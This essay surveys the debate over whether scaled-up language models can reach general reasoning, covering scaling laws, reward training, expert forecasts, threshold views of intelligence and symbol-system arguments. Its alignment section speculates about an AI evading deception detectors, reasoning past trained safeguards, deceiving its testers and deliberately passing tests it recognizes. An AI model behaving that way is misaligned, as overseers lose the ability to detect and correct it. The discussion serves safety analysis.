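# Can Scaled-Up Language Models Reach Human General Reasoning? The Arguments and the Evidence

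## What the debate is about

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers have made them far more capable since 2020, partly by making them bigger and partly by training them in new ways. Some researchers expect this work to produce artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a loose term for a machine that can do roughly the whole range of human mental work. Others think the models lack something that people have.

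*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 essay, gives a working definition of general reasoning as careful, step-by-step thinking that also works in unfamiliar situations. People fall short of this too. The essay's example is seven-dimensional tic-tac-toe, which is easy to define but very hard to play in one's head. Researchers also dispute whether general intelligence is one capacity or many.

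### How developers make a language model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer gathers a huge collection of text and cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then computes a penalty called the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, about 0.7 if it was 1/2, and about 4.6 if it was 1/100. The program shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, then repeats the process on more text. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

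*Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) presents a debate between an invented believer and skeptic about whether scaling can produce reasoning. The believer argues that a model needs some grasp of the gene-centred view of evolution to continue a passage from *The Selfish Gene* well, so training that rewards prediction also rewards understanding. The skeptic answers that Einstein did not become more intelligent once he had the theory of relativity. A model may likewise hold a great deal of other people's knowledge without being able to discover anything.

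Scaling means using more parameters, data and computing power while leaving the method largely unchanged. In 2020 OpenAI researchers reported that the loss follows a power law, falling as each of these grows, and that some of these trends hold over more than seven orders of magnitude. The loss is proportional to computing power raised to a small negative exponent, so each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the loss by the same fraction. This makes the gains predictable, but they are expensive, since with an exponent of −0.05, for example, ten times the computing power cuts the loss by about 11%.

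The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long objected that lower loss is not the goal. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) argues that getting better at predicting words is different from comprehension, and that the scaling laws are observed trends which may stop. The supply of text may also limit scaling. Patel's skeptic estimated that a model able to write a scientific paper would need about 100,000 times more data than seemed to exist. That estimate assumes the ability has to come from pretraining, but developers have since put much of their effort into the stages after it.

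To make a reasoning model, a developer gives a pretrained model problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, and then an answer. When the answer is right, the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make similar text more likely. This form of reinforcement learning needs a base model that already succeeds sometimes, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. Patel's believer describes a model that completes a long proof once in 100 attempts, then ten times, then 90, after which the developer moves on to harder problems. The skeptic replies that such training only brings out abilities the model already had from pretraining.

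Test-time computation is the computing power a model uses while it works on a problem. A standard network does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for each token it produces, so a model that has to answer immediately can do little computation first. A model that first writes several thousand tokens can write down partial results and build on them. A developer can also have the model make many attempts and keep the best one.

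Marcus doubted in February 2025 that this would be enough. He noted that developers were demonstrating the method on mathematics and code, where they can generate large amounts of verified training data, and he expected it to do worse on open-ended problems. The essay *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* had cited language models' failures at puzzles about stacking coloured blocks as evidence against them. The models failed almost completely once researchers disguised the wording. But o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, later did much better on both versions, and a note added to the essay says that this should shift readers significantly towards thinking that language models can reason generally.

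### Reasoning about relations

Many of the harder tests are meant to measure higher-order reasoning, which is reasoning about relations between relations, or about rules themselves. "Ann is taller than Bo" is a statement about two people. If Ann is taller than Bo and Bo is taller than Cy, then Ann is taller than Cy, and because this pattern holds for any three people, it is a fact about the relation "taller than". Someone who sees that "ancestor of" works the same way has related two relations, and can use a pattern learned from people's heights to draw conclusions about family trees.

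Logicians use a similar phrase in a stricter sense. First-order logic allows "for all" statements only about individual things, while higher-order logic also allows them about properties and relations. The principle of induction is an example of a higher-order statement: for every property P, if 0 has P, and if n + 1 has P whenever n has it, then every whole number has P.

The loose and strict senses don't always coincide. The rule that if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C is about a relation, yet first-order logic can state it, with "for all" ranging only over people. A program can also handle higher-order formulas correctly by following rules about their form, but that doesn't show whether it would detect, without a hint, that height and ancestry share a pattern. The dispute over language models is mostly about this ability to detect shared patterns.

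### Four different claims

People who argue about whether "scaling works" are often defending or attacking different things. At least four claims are in play:

- Pretraining alone is enough, given a large enough base model.
- Pretraining is enough once developers add reward training and test-time computation.
- Neural networks need a further ingredient that more of the same training will not supply.
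- No machine that works on symbols can reason as people do.

Nando de Freitas, then a researcher at DeepMind, came close to saying that pretraining alone would be enough. Marcus quotes his May 2022 post: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" Scaling mostly meant more pretraining in 2022, though de Freitas did not single it out. By December 2024, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was pointing to test-time computation as the next big thing.

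Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, holds a cautious version of the view that the whole present recipe may be enough. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, revisits his March 2025 article, in which he saw a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He expected four things to keep driving progress through 2028: pretraining, reinforcement learning, test-time computation, and software that lets models act as agents. This position is easily confused with the simpler one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that AI could plausibly do an AI researcher's job by 2027. His central graph showed only the growth of base models, but his argument also relied on tools and improvements made after pretraining.

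Some prominent researchers believe that language models lack something needed for human-level intelligence, but they disagree about what is missing. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports the views of two of them. Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for work on neural networks, said that training on text alone will never reach human-level intelligence. He wants systems that learn from video to predict the consequences of actions. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, took a milder view, saying "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs". The missing abilities he listed were learning from a few examples, learning continuously, long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning.

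Marcus would add symbolic AI, meaning explicit rules and logic, to neural networks. LeCun has called that combination "incompatible" with the way networks learn, according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*. The computer scientist Richard Sutton told the magazine that adding hand-crafted symbolic parts is "probably a mistake".

What counts as a further ingredient is unclear. Someone who said in 2022 that scaled-up pretraining lacked something could fairly say today that reward training was the missing ingredient. If a developer next finds a way for models to keep learning after release, Hassabis could call it a breakthrough, while Todd could call it another driver.

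The claim that no symbol-using machine can reason as people do is older than language models, and philosophers have argued for it more than engineers have. The claim is ambiguous because "symbols" may mean only rules that people write, or may also include the tokens that a trained network processes.

### How opinion has moved

The survey that skeptics most often cite comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. AAAI (2025) surveyed 475 people for its March 2025 report on the future of AI research. Of these, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. When asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

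The wording matters because journalists have since narrowed it. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* presented the result as being about language models, and Scientific American described a question about whether neural networks alone would be enough. But "current AI approaches" covers everything in use at the time, including the first reasoning models. So the 76% were doubting both pretraining alone and pretraining followed by reward training, and the figure doesn't separate the two doubts.

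AAAI also asked what minimum share of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. Of those who answered, 61.8% said half or more. Only slightly over 55% of respondents chose to answer the questions on reasoning, so that majority is about 160 people.

A year later, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters, known as "superforecasters", when they expected AGI. Most of the superforecasters ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a US intelligence forecasting tournament, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must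 also cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

In April and May 2026, the institute asked the panel how likely it was that most of them would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and in what year. The median expert gave a probability of 80%. If that agreement does happen, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance of it coming before 2039. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

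By November the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, expected far earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Most of the gap between the two groups is real disagreement, but part of it comes from their definitions, since a system can exist inside a company well before it is on sale at a reasonable price and a panel agrees that it qualifies.

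The same group had been moving its forecasts the other way a year earlier. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that other forecasters also moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in 2026.

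Most people expected AI to progress much more slowly in mathematics than it did. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a famous open problem was about 2054. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had estimated a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

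These misses are a good reason to distrust confident statements about what AI will not do soon. But both the misses and the forecasts are weak evidence about how AI gains new abilities. The panel's members often agree on a number for opposite reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found deep disagreement in their written explanations even where their forecasts pointed the same way. Lifland and colleagues extrapolate mainly from an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic. Their curves would look the same whether the speed-up came from bigger base models, reward training or some new design.

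People who expect AGI soon do not necessarily think present methods will produce it. Hassabis expects AGI in five to ten years, well before the panel's median, but thinks it needs new breakthroughs. One reader of *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* expected AGI soon because language models would get good enough to automate the search for better algorithms, and that search would find something to replace them. Both skeptics and believers could say this outcome supported their view.

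## Whether general intelligence is a single capacity

Asking whether language models will reach general intelligence makes most sense if general intelligence is a single capacity. Some researchers think it is, and that a system either has it or lacks it. Others think "general intelligence" is a loose name for a large collection of abilities, in which case models could get some of them from pretraining, some from reward training, and others not at all.

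### The case for a threshold

Thane Ruthenis (2023) argues in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* that a system either is generally intelligent or isn't, with nothing in between, and supports this with two analogies.

Ruthenis's first analogy is Turing-completeness. A system is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time and memory. Ordinary programming languages qualify, but a basic pocket calculator doesn't, however fast it is. So at least one important capability is all-or-nothing. The second analogy is probability theory. A few simple requirements for consistent reasoning determine the rules of probability, so anything that reasons correctly from incomplete information has to follow those rules. Ruthenis concludes that there may be only one way to have certain capabilities.

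Ruthenis thinks human intelligence works this way. People group things into new objects, treating a series of chess moves as a strategy or a mass of traders as a market. These objects follow different rules from their parts, and people learn those rules too. Memory limits how much people can handle at once, but Ruthenis treats this as a limit of quantity, which pen and paper can ease.

In the comments below the essay, Ruthenis splits general intelligence into a way to build a mental model of any system and a planning method that can use any such model without practice. Suppose you completely forgot tic-tac-toe, reread the rules, and had an hour to think before playing against a machine that moves at random. You would probably win easily. Ruthenis says you would see at once from the rules that the centre square is a good move, rather than relying mainly on practice games in your head.

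The analogies show that sharp thresholds exist, but not that planning has one. Turing-completeness applies only to the model-building part. A planner might be able to use many kinds of mental model but not others, or use them all with varying skill, and Ruthenis doesn't prove that this can't happen.

Ruthenis applies the idea to language models using the example of a made-up variable. If a prompt sets "vulpnftj" equal to −1 and asks for 3 + vulpnftj, a model answers 2, although the word almost certainly never appeared in its training data. He attributes this to a ready-made module for variables, with one slot for a name and another for a value. In his account, this module is the lowest level of a hierarchy that rises to modules for arithmetic equations, then equations in general, then mathematical reasoning. Other branches handle philosophy or literary analysis. The model works out which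 modules a prompt requires and fills in their slots.

On this view, a model can handle a huge variety of prompts, but only training can give it a new module. Psychologists distinguish crystallized intelligence, which is knowledge and skill already acquired, from fluid intelligence, which is the ability to solve new problems on the spot. Ruthenis thought the models of 2023 had a great deal of crystallized intelligence but no fluid intelligence, and that more scaling would add modules without adding the ability to make them.

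He conceded that modules can be very broad. A model that has learned a hundred board games may be able to play a new one, and enough modules would eventually amount to general intelligence. But he expected this to take a prohibitive amount of data and computing power, much like writing down the answer to every possible question.

### Replies to the threshold view

The essay's most persistent critic, a commenter called cfoster0, accepts that Turing-completeness has a threshold but points out that it is extremely low, since even a computer with a single instruction can meet it. If general intelligence is similar, neural networks may have crossed its threshold by 1995. Crossing it also achieves little by itself, because someone still has to find good programs to run. Planning methods that are fully general in theory have improved actual results much less than other changes have.

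cfoster0 thinks accumulated concepts, rules of thumb and tools matter most. In this view, people can do more than other animals because language and culture let them pass these on, which needs no special algorithm. Ruthenis answers that animals couldn't use language without the general algorithm. He also argues that if people weren't fully general, some animal behaviour and much of the universe would be permanently incomprehensible to them, and nobody has found anything like that. This is weak evidence, since people may not notice what they can't conceive of.

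The same critic can point out that people once thought logic, planning, strategy games, language and art each required a general core, and that engineers then automated them one at a time, often with quite different techniques. This doesn't prove that no remaining ability needs one, but the poor record of such claims is a reason to doubt the next.

Some commenters accept that general intelligence is all-or-nothing but deny that it appears suddenly. One expects the rules a model learns to become steadily broader until they cover everything, and thought the models of 2023 might already have reached that point. Another compares intelligence with the sum 1 + r + r² + …, which equals 1/(1 − r) when r is positive and below 1. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.9 lifts the sum from 2 to 10, and when r reaches 1 the sum grows without limit. If r were the number of further useful ideas that each new idea leads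 to, a steady improvement in r would produce modest gains for a long time and then runaway growth, so both sides would be partly right.

Their predictions did differ. Ruthenis gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, an under 2% chance of having any fluid intelligence. He was about 70% confident that existing training methods would not produce general intelligence, even with any obvious tweaks. He still expected AGI in less than ten years, after a design breakthrough about as large as the invention of the transformer, the type of network that language models use. One critic predicted that a good test would show modest fluid intelligence in 2023 models, and that later models would improve more or less continuously.

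There is no agreed measure of fluid intelligence that could settle the bet. But Ruthenis's description of the models' ideas in the essay as "stale", with no scientific breakthroughs among them, is now out of date, because AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics in 2026.

He had already argued, as a partial defence, that a language model has read about every field and so may reach a discovery by combining two known ideas when no single person knew both. He therefore suggested a harder test. Researchers would train a model only on what people knew up to some date, then guide it in small steps through an obscure branch of mathematics, so that it could reach the later results only by forming new concepts and reusing them. A long proof that depends on definitions the model introduced itself would come close to passing.

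However, this defence raises a problem, because the essay also claims that systems below the threshold are no use for original research. Today's models are of some use for it, so if they are below the threshold, that claim is wrong. If they are above it, then existing training methods were enough to cross it, unless reward training counts as the breakthrough he expected.

### Is human intelligence general?

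Yann LeCun rejects the idea that people have general intelligence. On a podcast in December 2025, he called the concept "complete BS" and said that people only seem general to themselves. His main example was chess, which he said people play badly because they can't remember and search enough possible moves. Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

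Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some extent, but he argued that a general system can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that brains and large AI models both come close to this. He also took the chess example as evidence that human intelligence is general, since people evolved to hunt and gather yet invented chess, science and the 747.

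LeCun and three colleagues answered two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They define universal intelligence as acting intelligently in every computable environment, and take Hassabis's general intelligence to mean adapting to any computable task given time and resources. They argue that people have neither. Even if the brain is roughly Turing-complete, which they don't take as obvious, people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

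No brain could learn every possible rule, but being unable to learn patternless ones doesn't make a learner narrow in any sense that matters for science or work. A panel of 100 on/off switches has 2¹⁰⁰ settings, so writing down a typical rule that assigns "yes" or "no" to every setting takes about 10³⁰ bits, far more than any brain could store. But a typical rule of this kind has no pattern, and nobody would need to learn it. Most rules that people care about can be stated briefly.

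The same problem affects the paper's use of the "no free lunch" theorem. The theorem shows that no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems, because for every world in which a pattern continues there is another in which it breaks. So a learner has to make assumptions about its world. But the theorem doesn't establish how narrow those assumptions must be, and assumptions that suit physics may also suit chemistry and engineering.

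Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialists should outperform generalists because resources are limited. A system that spreads a fixed amount of energy over more tasks has less for each. Their example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and they conclude that the same AI shouldn't both predict protein shapes and fold laundry. This argument is convincing when tasks have little in common. When tasks share structure, practice at one can help with another, as they acknowledge. Researchers would have to find out by experiment how much useful tasks have in common, since a definition can't settle it.

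They propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can adapt to outdo people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns. The idea is close to AI researcher François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills, except that they refuse to call it general. They leave open which tasks count as useful, which is a gap because a system may learn some tasks quickly and others slowly, and its overall speed then depends on which tasks the tester picks.

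In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun says that human intelligence "is not general at all", since a $30 gadget can beat us at chess. He also says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, which is at least as ambitious as most definitions of AGI. His disagreement with Hassabis is therefore partly about the word "general", but more substantially about whether language models can lead to that level of intelligence.

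Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. He was debating the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who published the exchange as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022). Since goals and environments vary, Pinker argued, there are as many intelligences as there are combinations of them. The best self-driving system, for example, would not necessarily be a good babysitter. He therefore expected no all-purpose superintelligence, "just better and better gadgets".

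Aaronson admitted that he had no definition of general intelligence and instead gave the example of a computer that simulates Einstein's brain a thousand times faster than the original. Given the physics of 1904, it would find special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. Together with similar simulations of other great thinkers, it would soon do most of the world's important intellectual work.

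Pinker replied that Einstein was not especially wise about world affairs, and that speed alone helps little with the search for theories. If each extra bit in a theory's description doubles the number of candidates, a thousandfold speed-up extends the search by only about ten bits. Experiments would also still take time. Aaronson answered that his simulated Einstein already had the real one's talent for skipping most of the candidates, in addition to the extra speed.

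Aaronson's example works whether or not intelligence is a single capacity. Einstein's brain may well have been a bundle of separate mechanisms, but the fast copy would still be formidable. Denying that general intelligence exists therefore gives little reason to expect machines' abilities to stay modest. Pinker's gadgets have also turned out differently from what he described. He remarked in 2022 that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write legal briefs, except as a demonstration. People now use language models for both, and often the same model. In a follow-up that July, Aaronson passed on a different objection from the writer Sarah Constantin, who pointed out that Pinker himself defends the statistical finding that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Pinker compares this general factor to horsepower, a meaningful number that doesn't explain how a car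 moves.

### Intelligence on many scales

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define intelligence much as Pinker does, as using information to achieve goals in environments, but they keep the word "general" and make it a matter of degree. An intelligence is more general if it can achieve a wider range of goals in a wider range of environments. They reject the idea of a single scale running from narrow AI through human level to superintelligence.

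The mathematics of the single scale is simple. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ w(μ) V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ, V(π, μ) is how well the agent does in environment μ, and w(μ) is the weight that environment gets. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection comes down to the weights, since they think no choice of them is better than all the others. Suppose a model scores 90 at proofs and 30 at making sense of a cluttered room, while a person scores 40 and 95. With equal weights the person wins by 67.5 to 60. If proofs count for three quarters, the model wins by 75 to about 54.

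This is a good argument against asking whether a model with such uneven scores is "at human level". It has less force once a system outperforms people on everything on the list, because the system's overall score is then higher whatever the weights are. How often the weights matter depends on how strongly different abilities correlate in AI systems, which researchers can measure.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that hardly any person would make. For example, an image classifier may mislabel a picture after someone changes it in ways people can't see. Experiments published in 2019 showed that the classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people don't notice, which counts against critics who have taken these mistakes as proof that such systems understand nothing. People have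 comparable weaknesses, such as being fooled by optical illusions, and nobody concludes from those that people lack general intelligence.

They conclude from this that a single result, whether a bizarre failure or an excellent result such as a high IQ score, doesn't show whether a system has broad ability. The same is true of results from a small group of tasks. But if a model consistently does well on familiar problems and fails on unfamiliar ones across many different tasks, that pattern is much better evidence about how it works than any single blunder.

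Researchers often disagree about such evidence because they start from different ideas of intelligence, according to *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025). The paper calls people who believe in one universal capacity "realists" and those who believe in many capacities that can't be ranked "pluralists", and describes a range of mixed positions in between. The two groups would disagree about desert ants, which find their way home by tracking the distance and direction they have travelled. A realist would say that ants and people solve the same route-finding problem by different means, while a pluralist would say that it is the same problem only because an observer describes it that way.

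Realists and pluralists interpret the same results about language models differently. When bigger models improve on many tasks at once, realists see progress towards general intelligence, while pluralists see developers getting better at their own tests. When a model fails at planning, realists expect an engineering fix, while pluralists suspect that the model is the wrong kind of system. When an ability appears suddenly, pluralists suspect that the scoring makes gradual improvement look abrupt. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and earns credit only if all are right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time succeeds on about 1% of attempts. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it succeeds on 36% of attempts, and at 99% it succeeds on 82%.

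Oldenburg and colleagues point out that if strict pluralism counts every strategy that suits its environment as intelligent, then nearly every surviving species is intelligent and the word explains nothing. Their division between realists and pluralists also doesn't closely match the division over scaling, because whether intelligence is one thing and whether present methods can produce it are separate questions. Ruthenis is a firm realist who thinks scaling won't produce general intelligence, while LeCun expects machines to match people in every domain even though he sounds like a pluralist.

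### What this means for alignment

Ruthenis wrote his essay mainly because a threshold would make it much harder to get AI systems to pursue what people intend (alignment). Methods that developers test on systems below the threshold could fail on systems above it.

If researchers learned to detect the module a model uses for deception, a generally intelligent system could build a new procedure that does the same job indirectly, and the detector would miss it. The system could also build such a procedure if researchers removed the original module. A trained reflex against harmful plans might not last either, since the system could reason its way past it, as people do when they overcome phobias in therapy. Weaker models that developers use to supervise the system would be unable to follow its new ways of thinking.

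Ruthenis accepts that the first generally intelligent systems might be weak enough to study safely, but worries that nobody would recognize them, because the general part would at first have little influence on what the system does. Researchers would mostly be learning about the rest of the system. One commenter objected that if the jump ends at or below human level, developers can still learn from their mistakes. Ruthenis agreed in principle, but thought that without much better tools for inspecting a model's workings, developers would probably train it past that point before noticing.

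If generality comes by degrees, developers have more evidence to work from, because each model is somewhat like the last and problems should show up in mild forms first. cfoster0 argues that AI developers already know how to supervise a gradual build-up of learned content. Pinker goes further and expects separate hazards, such as unemployment or fraud, that need separate remedies, as fires and drownings do. On regulation, Oldenburg and colleagues say that realists tend to favour rules based on a model's general capabilities, while pluralists tend to favour rules for each use. They give the European Union's AI Act as an example of the second approach, although it also has rules for general-purpose models.

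Gradual progress doesn't guarantee that lessons from earlier models will apply to later ones. One commenter thought the crux was whether alignment gets easier as models improve, because they understand better what people want, or harder, because they become more aware of themselves and of the advantages of gaining power. Either change could be gradual. Uneven abilities add a further risk, since a model might become very good at deceiving its testers while still making silly mistakes elsewhere, and those mistakes could lead the testers to underestimate it.

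Even if a safety method works for a long time, that doesn't show which view is right, because Ruthenis also expects such methods to work until a system crosses the threshold. Failures would be more informative. A method that gets slightly worse with each new model would fit the gradual view. A sudden failure would fit Ruthenis's view, but it could also happen because a model had gradually become good enough at recognizing tests to start passing them on purpose.

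## Whether reasoning can be built from symbols

People who say that nobody will build human reasoning from symbols may mean one of two things. Some mean that programmers can't write enough rules by hand, so a machine has to learn from data. Others mean that a language model only produces strings that look like the output of a system of rules, such as grammatical English or working code, and has no such system inside it. The first objection favours neural networks but the second counts against them, so anyone who makes both has to explain where a machine's rules should come from.

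### The symbol system hypothesis

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who helped to found AI research in the 1950s, thought that intelligence depends on manipulating symbols. *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their lecture published in 1976, defines a physical symbol system as a machine that holds expressions, which are structures made of symbols, and has processes that create, change, copy and destroy them. An expression designates an object if the machine can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. Some expressions designate processes, which the machine can carry out. In a calendar program, for example, "dentist, Tuesday, 3 pm" designates an appointment, and "remind me an hour before" designates something the program can do. The definition also requires that a symbol can stand for any expression and that the machine has practically unlimited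 room for expressions. Ordinary computers come close to meeting the definition.

Their hypothesis is that such a system has the "necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Sufficient" means that any large enough symbol system can be organized to show general intelligence. "Necessary" means that any generally intelligent system, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be a symbol system. They compare the hypothesis with the germ theory of disease, as a broad claim about nature that could be wrong. But a single generally intelligent system without symbols would refute the claim that symbols are necessary, whereas germ theory survives the discovery of diseases that germs don't cause.

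Language models are little evidence against the claim that symbols are sufficient, because they run on ordinary computers, which are symbol systems. If one becomes generally intelligent, its developers will have organized a symbol system to be generally intelligent. But Newell and Simon present their hypothesis as a stronger claim, about the architecture of the intelligent system itself. On a chip that runs a language model, the symbols stand for the network's parameters and activity levels, and there may be no symbol for "dog". The dispute is therefore about whether the network, as well as the chip, is a symbol system.

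A network with notes and tools may qualify as a symbol system even if the network alone doesn't. A reasoning model writes expressions in its chain of thought and then reads them back. When it writes a program and has a computer run it, the program is an expression that designates a process, and the computer carries out that process.

### Dogs chase cats, cats chase dogs

In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made the best-known argument that networks can't explain human thought. They argued against connectionism, the attempt to explain the mind as a network of simple connected units.

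In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn start from a fact about people that they call systematicity. Anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". A tourist who learned a language by memorizing an enormous phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, which never happens to native speakers.

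A grammar explains why. If a sentence can consist of a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase, and "dogs" and "cats" are both noun phrases, either can go in either place. Someone who knows 100 nouns and 50 suitable verbs can form 100 × 50 × 100 = 500,000 sentences from 150 words. The pattern also requires words to mean roughly the same thing wherever they appear, so idioms like "kicked the bucket" don't fit it.

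Fodor and Pylyshyn then move from language to thought. People who can think that dogs chase cats can also think that cats chase dogs, so the two thoughts must consist of the same parts in a different arrangement. They conclude that the mind uses a "language of thought" with its own grammar.

They argue that networks give no reason to expect this. In a simple network, each idea has its own node, and training strengthens the connections between nodes that are often active together. A designer could include a node for "dogs chase cats" but none for "cats chase dogs" just as easily as include both. Connectionism therefore allows for a mind that can think only 74 unrelated thoughts, and can't explain why nobody has such a mind.

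They say that a network that avoids the problem by containing structured expressions and rules is only the hardware on which a symbol system runs. *Systematicity redux* describes this as a dilemma for connectionists, who either fail to explain systematicity or explain it with a language of thought, and so offer no alternative to that theory.

The argument slightly overstates what symbols provide. They make systematicity easy to achieve, but whether it is guaranteed depends on the choice of grammar. A programmer could write a grammar in which "dogs" may appear only before the verb and "cats" only after it, and the result would still be a symbol system.

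Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, makes the more serious objection that the argument proves too much. Fodor and Pylyshyn agree that engineers can build a network that works as a general-purpose computer and can run a symbol system, but their reasoning about nodes makes no exception for such a network, so it would rule that network out too. The brain is also much like a network, yet people's thoughts are systematic.

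Chalmers traces the mistake to the assumption that each concept has a fixed place in the network. Suppose a network represents "dogs" as (1, 2) and "cats" as (3, 1), and represents a sentence by adding its nouns. "Dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" both become (4, 3), which doesn't show which animal is chasing the other. If the network instead uses four numbers, with the chaser's pair first, "dogs chase cats" becomes (1, 2, 3, 1) and "cats chase dogs" becomes (3, 1, 1, 2). Trained networks combine the numbers less tidily, but they can also represent a word differently according to its role.

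Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that the four-number version is just a symbol system written in numbers. Chalmers accepts that this is true of some networks, but he reports experiments in which a network operated directly on the mixed patterns, in a way quite unlike a classical symbol system. He adds that even if networks could only implement symbol systems, this would not be a serious objection to connectionism as a theory of mind. It would matter even less to a developer, who wants a machine that reasons, whether or not it implements a symbol system.

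So the argument gives a good reason to test whether networks are systematic, because nothing in their design forces them to be, but it doesn't set a limit on what they can do. Small networks often failed such tests even after training on perfectly systematic data, although a method that gives them practice at generalizing has since helped.

### Symbols as something learned

In *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, the philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun say they think machines can learn to use symbols much as people do. They agree that human-like AI has to be able to manipulate symbols, and that this takes precision: (3 − 2) − 1 is 0, but 3 − (2 − 1) is 2. But they deny that the ability has to be built in.

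Browning and LeCun cite the history of AI as evidence against building symbolic reasoning into a system. Programmers could easily write rules for logic and arithmetic, but not for everything people know about the world or for a category as vague as "chair", a problem researchers called the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. A network can learn what chairs look like from many pictures, through a long series of small adjustments. Browning and LeCun argue that it can learn to follow rules in the same way, from examples of people using symbols correctly.

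They give a similar account of human evolution. On this view, symbols, which include maps and rituals as well as words, are mainly cultural inventions that helped people cooperate. Silent reasoning in words or numbers is a private version of these public practices. Most common sense needs no symbols, because people and animals can imagine what would happen in different situations and choose the best outcome.

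Fodor and Pylyshyn would disagree, and experiments on animals could help settle the question. They bet that animals without language are systematic too. If they are right, any animal that can learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle can also learn to pick the one in which the triangle is larger. Systematic thought would then be much older than human culture. Browning and LeCun could still say that animals get this ability from a learned model of the world that contains no symbols, and Chalmers's reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn suggests that this is at least possible.

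The two sides interpret some failures differently. When asked for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel, the image generator DALL-E sometimes drew a pink beagle. According to Browning and LeCun, Gary Marcus sees such mistakes as proof that the system doesn't understand how the parts of a sentence fit together. Browning and LeCun see them as a matter of degree and expect networks to improve. But although they defend learning, they also say that scaling alone won't produce human-like intelligence.

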